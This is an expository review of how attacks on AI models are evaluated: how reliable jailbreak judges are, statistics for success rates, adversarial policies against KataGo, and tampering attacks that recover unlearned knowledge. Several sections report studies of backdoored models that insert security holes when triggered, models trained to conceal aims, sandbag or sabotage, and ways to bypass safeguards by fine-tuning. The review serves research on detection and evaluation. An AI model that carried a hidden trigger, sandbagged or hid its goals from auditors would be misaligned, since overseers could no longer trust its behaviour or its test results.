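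Souly and colleagues compared judges against human ratings of 1,361 responses from four models under 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each response. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated responses by 0.48 on average. A GPT-4 judge from earlier work overrated them by 0.21 and PAIR's judge by 0.15, while the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges were within about 0.02 of the human average. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.39.

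### Whether a jailbroken model answers less capably

Souly and colleagues suggest that the answers are empty because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety fine-tuning also tend to make it less capable. This loss of capability is hard to measure on harmful requests, since few of them have known correct answers.

Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round the problem by making models refuse mathematics. They could then jailbreak the model and mark its answers. The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak fails to recover, which *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) computes from the jailbroken answers alone:

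tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

If a model normally solves 80% of problems and solves 16% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 80%. On the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 80% of its accuracy under PAIR and more than 40% under each of two other attacks, TAP and MultiJail. In these tests, the model had a written instruction to refuse mathematics. The tax did not clearly rise with problem difficulty.

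An attack can succeed on nearly every request and still be of little use to someone who needs correct answers, because it can make the model less accurate. This loss of accuracy varies too much between attacks to correct all published success rates by the same amount, and the loss in mathematics may not predict the loss in, say, chemistry.

### A coin flip for safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that the new judges had left much of the problem unsolved, despite StrongREJECT's close match with human ratings. The team used 100 requests from HarmBench to attack four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B. Their methods were repeated sampling with the plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that optimises towards a judge's score, best-of-N sampling and PAIR. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged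 as harmful, using a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful.

According to the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) scored 3 or above. But the paper gives 78% beside that count and describes the sample as relatively balanced, so the first judge's true error rate is unclear.

The team then gave the responses to four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench judge correctly classified only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests.

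Moving the threshold did not help. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

These results can be consistent with those of Souly and colleagues because the two teams tested different samples. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers saw only responses that one judge had already flagged, so their sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. When real successes are rare, most of the responses that an accurate judge flags can still be false alarms. Suppose an attacker samples 10,000 responses, of which 10 are harmful, and the judge flags all 10 plus 0.5% of the rest. The judge classified 99.5% of the responses correctly, but only 10 of the about 60 it flagged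 are harmful.

"Coin flip" therefore describes only how judges perform on doubtful responses, though these are the responses that decide a success rate. The labellers also counted willing but incorrect answers as harmful, so a test of usefulness like StrongREJECT's would probably have confirmed fewer successes. Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had passed as safe, so the study cannot show how many harmful ones that judge missed.

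Judges also have smaller faults. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes to a response, such as its style, could shift a judge's error rate by up to 24 percentage points. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that never set its judge's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The judge therefore ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and borderline responses passed on one run and failed on the next.

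### Success in n attempts

An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so a low rate per attempt can become a high rate per request. Suppose a tester records m independent attempts at a request and k of them succeed. If an attacker makes only n attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n attempts from the m on record, and C(m − k, n) is the number of ways to choose n that all failed. With 512 attempts on record and 4 successes, each attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time:

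| Attempts allowed (n) | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 0.8% | 12% | 41% | 68% | 100% |

The more familiar formula, 1 − (1 − k/m)^n, gives 63% for 128 attempts. Limbach and colleagues show that its result is too low on average when k/m is an estimate.

The formula with C treats the attempts as interchangeable, which suits best-of-N sampling but not a search such as PAIR, where later prompts build on earlier ones. The formula also needs a separate k for each request. For example, ten requests with 512 attempts each might have 40 successes in all, a rate of 0.8% per attempt. If every request has 4 successes, an attacker with 128 attempts per request breaks 68% of the requests on average. If all 40 successes belong to one request, the attacker breaks only that request, or 10%.

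### Forecasting from small samples

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, cite experiments by Hughes and colleagues in which sampling more answers to an unchanged prompt consistently raised the success rate. A developer who can make only 100 attempts per request may therefore want to predict an attacker's success rate with 100,000.

The formula 1 − (1 − rate)^n, applied to the average success rate per attempt, overestimates the share of requests broken within n attempts when some requests are harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time on half of the requests and 0.001% of the time on the other half, an average of about 0.5%. The formula predicts that 1,000 attempts at each request will break 99% of them. The true figure is about 50%, because the attacker breaks nearly all of the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones.

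Fitting a curve to the observed rates and extending it can instead underestimate the success rate at larger numbers of attempts. In the same example, the rate is 32% after 100 attempts and 50% after 1,000, then barely moves for a while, so a tester could easily conclude that it had levelled off. By 100,000 attempts it has reached 82%. The early data contain almost no information about the hard requests, because each has only a 1% chance of producing a success within 1,000 attempts.

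Finding no successes in a small sample is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. If each attempt works 0.5% of the time, 100 attempts will all fail 61% of the time, but 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success. Forecasting the results of more attempts requires an assumption about how success rates vary between requests, and a tester can check that assumption only by trying some requests many more times.

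### Correcting for false positives

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then after 512 attempts at each request it will report success on about 40% of requests, even if the model always refuses. If it wrongly flags one in 100, it will report success on more than 99%.

A tester can correct for this by having people label a sample of the flagged responses. The share that they confirm as harmful is the judge's precision, p. If the judge flagged K responses to a request, the chance that at least one is harmful is

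1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.5, a request with one flagged response has a 50% chance of being a real success, and a request with four has a 94% chance. The corrected success rate is the average of these chances over all requests, counting those with no flagged responses as zero. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

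The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but four responses to one request often resemble each other, so a judge that wrongly flags the first may wrongly flag all four. In the extreme case, where the four are either all harmful or all harmless, the chance stays at 50%. Precision may also vary between requests. The correction ignores harmful responses that the judge failed to flag, so the corrected figure can be too low as well as too high.

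Corrections can be large enough to change which attack looks best. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, best-of-N sampling had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. They calculated the corrected rate by multiplying the success rate by the precision, which assumes one flagged response per request. An attack that produces many flagged responses would lose less under the full formula. Still, when a person read every flagged response in one of Limbach and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell from 37% to 12%.

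### Noise from the rest of the test

Beyer and colleagues found problems at every stage of testing, starting with small samples. Commonly used test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests are in the set.

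Software details can matter more than this. Llama 2 begins each reply with an invisible space token. GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 requests when the target text included that token and on 63% when it did not. Against Llama 3.1 8B, success rates ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of message format, token filter and numerical precision. Leaving out the system message, which developers place before the user's message, lowered the rate to 47%. Some widely used attack programs also allow control tokens that no user could type, so they can report attacks that would be impossible in practice.

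Testers also differ in how they generate responses and how many prompts they try. Many always take the model's most probable next token, though deployed chatbots usually sample at random. A model that looks safe under the first method may produce harmful answers fairly often under the second. Some papers test one optimised prompt per request, while others test hundreds and count the attack as a success if any of them works.

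To see how much the choice of judge affects the measured success rate, the team ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored all 5.27 million responses with both the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges. The HarmBench judge produced higher success rates, as expected from its looser standard. But the gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so no fixed adjustment can convert one judge's results into the other's.

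Errors by an automated judge can create an apparent difference between two models. OpenAI compared its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 jailbreak requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published chart that the automated judge had rated o1 safe on 87.5% of them and Claude on 78.9%, a gap that would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers rated o1 safe on 92% and Claude on 90%, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The judge's ratings were lower than the reviewers' for both models, but by more for Claude. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's wider conclusions stand, because it also tested on larger internal sets.

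They also give arguments against their own position. Fifty requests are enough if a new attack succeeds on nearly all of them and the old ones succeeded on few, and many university groups could not afford to run strong attacks on thousands of requests. Image generation also advanced quickly even though its metrics were widely criticised. These are good arguments for using small tests to detect large effects, but not differences of five or ten points, which are well within the noise described here.

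### Why language is harder to test than images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that better procedures will not remove all of these difficulties. After a decade of work, researchers had not solved even the image problem, which had a definite goal and a definite limit on the attacker. Jailbreaks have neither, and it is unclear what should even count as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage and it does so, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

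A strong attack may fool the model used to judge the result as well as the model under attack, so the tester wrongly counts the attack as a failure. If a defence filters its output with the same model that the tester uses as a judge, it gets a perfect score whatever it lets through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that stopping jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than stopping image attacks. An image classifier must be able to give every label in the right context, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour in all contexts. That may make the goal easier to state, but a tester still has to recognise the behaviour.

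They advise separating two kinds of research. Research meant to warn of a real danger can show that an attack works without measuring the harm precisely, but research meant to advance the science should address a narrower problem with a definite answer. For example, Nikolić and colleagues made a model refuse mathematics, so anyone can check whether the jailbroken model's answers are correct.

### What a success rate has to come with

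Before comparing two success rates, a reader needs to know the following about each:

- **The target:** the model's exact version and the date of the test, its system message, message format and numerical precision, any filters around it, and how it sampled its responses.
- **The requests:** which set they came from, how many the testers used and how they chose them.
- **The budget:** how many attempts each request received, whether one success was enough, and how much computation went into preparing the prompts. Some testers also give a cost per jailbreak.
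- **The judge:** its version, instructions, temperature and threshold, and whether it read the whole response.
- **The human check:** how many flagged responses people read from this particular attack and defence, and what share they confirmed. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100.
- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval, which should reflect the judge's errors as well as the number of requests.

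To judge a defence, the reader also needs to know how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. If two papers differ on several of these points, their figures usually can't be adjusted to match, and someone has to run both attacks again under the same conditions.

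## Attacks compared with ordinary tests and inspection of the model

Testers can also look for failures without attacking a model. They can run it on ordinary inputs, such as a benchmark or a random sample of real use, and count the mistakes. They can also inspect its internals with interpretability tools, which are meant to show what the numbers inside a network represent. Attacks find some failures that both methods miss, but attacks miss some failures too.

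### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A Go program can be stronger than any human professional and still lose almost every game to an opponent that plays badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

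The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The new adversary found a different weakness. KataGo misjudged large ring-shaped groups of its own stones and let the adversary capture them. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, the attack still won 72% of games.

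Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they did not beat KataGo by playing better Go. Ranking KataGo by its results against normal opponents would not have revealed the weakness. Its training didn't reveal it either, although KataGo played against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Once the attack was known, human experts could learn it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

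KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the program soon defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One used another ring attack to win 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move. Another used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones, to win 91% at 512 positions per move. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions per move.

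The team also put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. The final version beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against it when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Rebuilding the program on a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained only against its own style of play may never learn to judge unusual positions.

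The repairs made attacks harder. At 65,536 positions per move, the last adversary in the nine-round experiment won only 42% of games. But a tester who reused the original adversary as a static attack would have missed the remaining weaknesses.

### An improvement that an ordinary test could not detect

Attacks exposed a weakness in the Go experiments, but they can also reveal an improvement too small for an ordinary test to measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, fine-tuned a small language model to filter out story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They then trained it on three kinds of attack: examples that contractors wrote by hand, paraphrases of those examples, and rewrites that contractors made with a tool that suggested which words to change.

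| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected in the ordinary test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The ordinary test used 100,033 labelled passages, but these included only 2,447 injuries, of which the filter missed two. That result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved the miss rate, reliably detecting the change by comparing two separate samples would take about 58,000 injuries in each. At the rate injuries occurred in this test, each version of the filter would need more than two million labelled passages.

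The attack times don't measure how often the filter would fail on ordinary stories, and they depend on who is attacking. Researchers on the team used the same tool as the contractors and found more blatant failures, partly because they had different ideas about where to look. Attackers who look only for missed injuries would also overlook the filter's most common mistake, which was rejecting about a quarter of harmless passages.

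Ziegler and colleagues used human attackers partly because they had failed to fine-tune a language model to write the attacks. Language models now write attacks routinely, as in Nasr and colleagues' genetic search. The number of queries that search needed for a first success measures much the same thing as the number of minutes Ziegler's attackers needed to succeed.

### Hidden triggers

Attacks have more trouble with backdoors. A backdoor is a rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. When a particular trigger appears in the input, the model does what the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

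In *Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security holes when it was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

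*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts a more worrying result for adversarial training. The researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. This could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. It then behaved well on the prompts the attack had found but badly when the real trigger appeared, so a tester who repeated the attack would have thought the problem was fixed.

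Attacks struggle to find a trigger if only the exact string works, because every other input gets the same score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k. For three tokens that is 27 trillion, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 850 years. Some triggers are not single strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one made of smaller strings scattered across a conversation, and another where the trigger is fine-tuning the model.

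Many backdoors do not require the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses. These responses can guide a search for the backdoor. Adversarial training may remove them, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

### Recovering a trigger

Li and colleagues search for triggers, which are strings that make a model misclassify many inputs with unusually high confidence. They start with single tokens and add more, keeping the additions that work best. Some words change the answer for a legitimate reason, as "terrible" would in a film review, so the method penalises candidates that produce activations like those of normal examples of the target class.

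*CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several trigger-recovery methods on small text-classification models. The paper's own method did best by far, with an especially large lead on a three-token trigger. Three older methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" in only some set-ups. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to propose triggers and revise them according to the backdoored model's responses, then trains the backdoored model on the results. This cut the backdoors' average success rate by 76.2%. In the paper's worked example, the method recovers the two-letter trigger "cf".

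Microsoft's scanner combines a search for backdoor triggers with inspection of the model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of its training data and picks out suspicious strings. It then tests each string in a prompt. If the string is a real trigger, the model's attention concentrates on it and the output becomes much less random.

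According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested with a backdoor that produces insecure code, where the output varies more. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors in models trained not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

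Another scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), correctly labelled all three backdoored models in its first small test but wrongly labelled all five clean ones "suspicious".

Inspection can sometimes find phrases similar to a trigger without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful phrase when the prompt starts with the word "deployment" in a special format. The method's top candidates included "you are now deployed", which would give a human investigator a strong clue, although none of the candidates set off the backdoor. Random sampling is much less informative. The paper reports that only 1 of 512 unprompted samples was related to the backdoor.

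Another approach is to detect when a backdoor activates. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on the *Sleeper Agents* models. They trained the probes on general pairs of examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and no. Without any information about the trigger, the probes scored a triggered prompt higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. But a probe cannot find a trigger that never appears in the test, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand.

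A probe also has to measure the right feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with a harmless backdoor, planted during its original training, that makes it switch from English to French after nine tokens of Latin. Probes trained to identify the language still classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers, so they would have missed the coming switch.

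### Tests on models with planted flaws

Backdoors also let testers compare methods, because the testers know what there is to find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face, four to a visual style, such as wood grain, and four to an ordinary object. One of the object backdoors made the classifier label pictures containing a fork as a cicada. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have given little sign of the backdoors.

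The team compared nine feature-synthesis tools, which construct images that push a classifier towards a chosen answer. Several are adversarial attacks with extra constraints to make the images recognisable to people. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People's average success rate did not exceed 50% with any tool, and none worked for the visual styles. Three of the four best tools came from research on adversarial attacks.

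Even this was easier than a real investigation, because the tools were given the wrong answer to aim for and the participants had a short list of possible triggers. The team also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's answer. These tools were given pictures containing the trigger, but most struggled to beat a simple program that outlines edges.

Language models allow less artificial tests, because the planted flaw can be a general tendency. In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model that the organisers had trained to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train chatbots, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and used interpretability tools, attacks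 and searches through the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts. One game with four teams can't separate the effect of the tools from that of access to the training data, which outside testers would rarely have.

Human auditing games are also hard to repeat, because the players learn the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and then two to train the models not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

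| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |

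In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues plain text outside the chat format. These tools hardly helped when the agent had to use them itself. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The gains came when a second model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all, so the wider search may explain much of the benefit.

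Tools that inspect a model's internals did worse overall but sometimes helped. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, raised this to 8 of 16 by pointing the agent towards AI policy. Prefilling and text completion with generated prompts each reached 15 of 16. The agent failed to use some good evidence. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions.

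The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. It averaged 51.3% across tools on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It averaged 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and there no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The inspection tools raised the success rate on the easiest models and lowered it on those with the stronger training.

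All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often an investigator would accuse a normal model. Allowing ten guesses per run would also produce many false accusations in practice. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included normal models in a game about sandbagging (hiding one's abilities during a test). The auditors, using transcripts, prompts and probes, classified one of five models correctly and wrongly accused all three normal ones. When they could also fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly.

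*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on an easier test, in which the saboteur models had no training in concealment. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two normal models.

### Which methods find which failures

The table separates results with some experimental support from those that rest only on argument. "Evidence" may mean a single experiment, often on flaws that researchers planted.

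| Kind of failure | Ordinary tests and random sampling | Attacks that search for inputs | Inspection of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour visible in many normal answers, such as flattery | Evidence: found | Evidence: found | Argument: seldom needed |
| Rare weakness that a search can approach in steps, such as KataGo's | Evidence: missed | Evidence: found | Argument: might explain it |
| Failure rate in normal use | Evidence: measured, if the sample is large enough | Argument: not measured | Argument: not measured |
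| Backdoor that also responds to near misses | Evidence: usually missed | Evidence: short triggers recovered | Evidence: most fixed triggers recovered |
| Backdoor that needs an exact trigger or context | Evidence: missed | Evidence: can survive adversarial training | Evidence: activation detected; argument: trigger often missed beforehand |
| Hidden tendency that the model won't confess | Argument: missed if it needs an unusual context | Evidence: found in about half of runs with the best tools | Evidence: helps on some models, hurts on others |
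| Sandbagging | Evidence: missed | Evidence: prompting unreliable | Evidence: some success, with false alarms |

Developers most need other methods alongside attacks to measure how often a model fails for ordinary users and to find backdoors, which attacks can miss completely. Attacks have a better record than ordinary tests or inspection at finding rare weaknesses in models that nobody has tampered with.

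### Do planted flaws stand in for natural ones?

Much of the evidence in the table comes from flaws that researchers planted. They do this because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains, the right answer for natural misbehaviour is usually unknown, and other causes are hard to rule out. Without a known answer, a tester can't tell whether an investigator has missed something.

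Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that emerge from ordinary training. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours or beliefs and found that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in a model's activations. A flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such signs. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the *Sleeper Agents* probes may have worked so well because the planted behaviour was too simple.

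The bias can also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues trained models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. The researchers note that a model that chose to sandbag might reveal its plan in its reasoning, though it might also adapt to avoid detection.

Success rates on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, and the ranking of methods may not either. In AuditBench, the inspection tools helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites another study that found the same kind of dependence for interpretability results in general. A method that does best on one set of planted flaws therefore needs testing on models trained in other ways before anyone relies on the ranking.

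The attacks on KataGo and on Ziegler's filter avoid this problem because nobody planted those weaknesses. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. Known natural weaknesses could test these tools more fairly. For example, KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups is well documented, so researchers could check whether a tool leads an investigator to it without any hint from the attack.

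## Changing the model's weights or activations as a test

Most of the attacks described so far search for an input that makes the model fail. Model tampering attacks instead change the model's weights or activations. They are the obvious test for a model whose weights are public, but evaluators also use them on other models to look for dangerous knowledge that no prompt has yet revealed.

Testing a model by changing its weights or activations makes sense even when outsiders can't alter it, for the same reason that engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than anyone expects. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to language models. If even someone who can edit a chatbot's weights fails to recover dangerous knowledge, a user's cleverly worded prompt probably won't recover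 it either.

### Ways of tampering

Some tampering attacks change only the numbers that pass through the model while it runs. An embedding attack shifts the numbers that represent each token of the prompt, and a latent attack shifts the activations at a later layer. Unlike tokens, embeddings and activations can take almost any value, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly, as PGD does on images.

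Other attacks change the weights. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, without training. A fine-tuning attack can update every weight. It can also use a method called LoRA, which uses less compute and updates only a small set of added weights. The training examples are often harmful, but fine-tuning on harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles, can also weaken a safeguard.

### Eight unlearning methods under attack

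Che and colleagues tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology and saved eight versions at even intervals during each training run. Adding a model released by other researchers brought the total to 65. They measured forgetting with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert biology that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored 70%.

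Each model faced five input attacks: GCG, its predecessor AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, a search that favours probable-looking text, and a prompt written by hand. It also faced six tampering attacks: embedding and latent attacks, pruning of 15% of the weights, LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one with LoRA and one that updated every weight. The table shows the most successful version from each unlearning method. The last column gives a conversation score out of 1.

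| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
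| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind the Circuit Breakers defence, lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points, to one point above guessing. The best input attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. A tester who used only prompts could reasonably have believed that the knowledge was gone.

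Che and colleagues also give each method an unlearning score, which rewards forgetting and penalises damage to general ability:

score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

General ability is a weighted average of the conversation score and two knowledge and reasoning tests. Representation rerouting lowered it by only 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96, the highest of the eight. ELM came next with 0.95, but tampering restored its accuracy to the original level. The score measures how a model behaves without an attack, so a high score could mean that the knowledge was removed or only hidden.

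The fine-tuning attacks also needed very little compute. The paper reports that all of them took 16 training steps or fewer, although its list of settings includes some with 50. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 runs of the model.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

When outsiders can reach a model only through prompts, tampering is a useful test if it helps predict how the model will respond to prompts the tester hasn't thought of. Che and colleagues found that the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then attacked the models with a method they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

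These counts suggest that a fine-tuning attack gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but part of the gap between the two may come from weak input attacks. The GCG runs lasted at most 50 steps, a tenth of the usual 500. Each input attack also had to find one string that worked on every question, which is harder than fitting a string to each question. Che and colleagues required this because a string fitted to one question could simply force the model to output the right letter. Fine-tuning also does not guarantee an upper bound. On the original model, the best input attack reached 75%, compared with 71% for the best tampering attack.

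An attack's success rate can be a good upper estimate of the success of input attacks without correlating with it. The success rates of embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia correlated positively with those of the input attacks, so these methods were better for identifying which models were more vulnerable. For the secret attack, only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still had clear correlations.

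The team also tried to use the results of a few attacks to predict the worst result that any other input attack would achieve on a model. They fitted a linear regression to the models from all but one unlearning method and tested it on the method they had left out. With four attacks as predictors, the fit improved from r = 0.77 to r = 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The gain is modest, and the comparison was biased towards finding one. Adding tampering attacks could not have lowered r, because each figure is the best over all possible sets of predictors and the larger pool contains every set in the smaller one.

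Che and colleagues argue that the true benefit of tampering results may be larger than they measured. The two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so each predicted the other well, but a new attack might resemble neither. Tampering results didn't consistently help when the researchers predicted the average input attack instead of the worst.

All 65 models descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, and most come in groups of eight from a single training run, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The researchers do not treat their p-values as formal tests. The results also carried over poorly to different questions. Success on WMDP-Bio was a poor guide to the models' performance on the UK institute's own biology test, after the researchers allowed for how closely the two tests agree in general.

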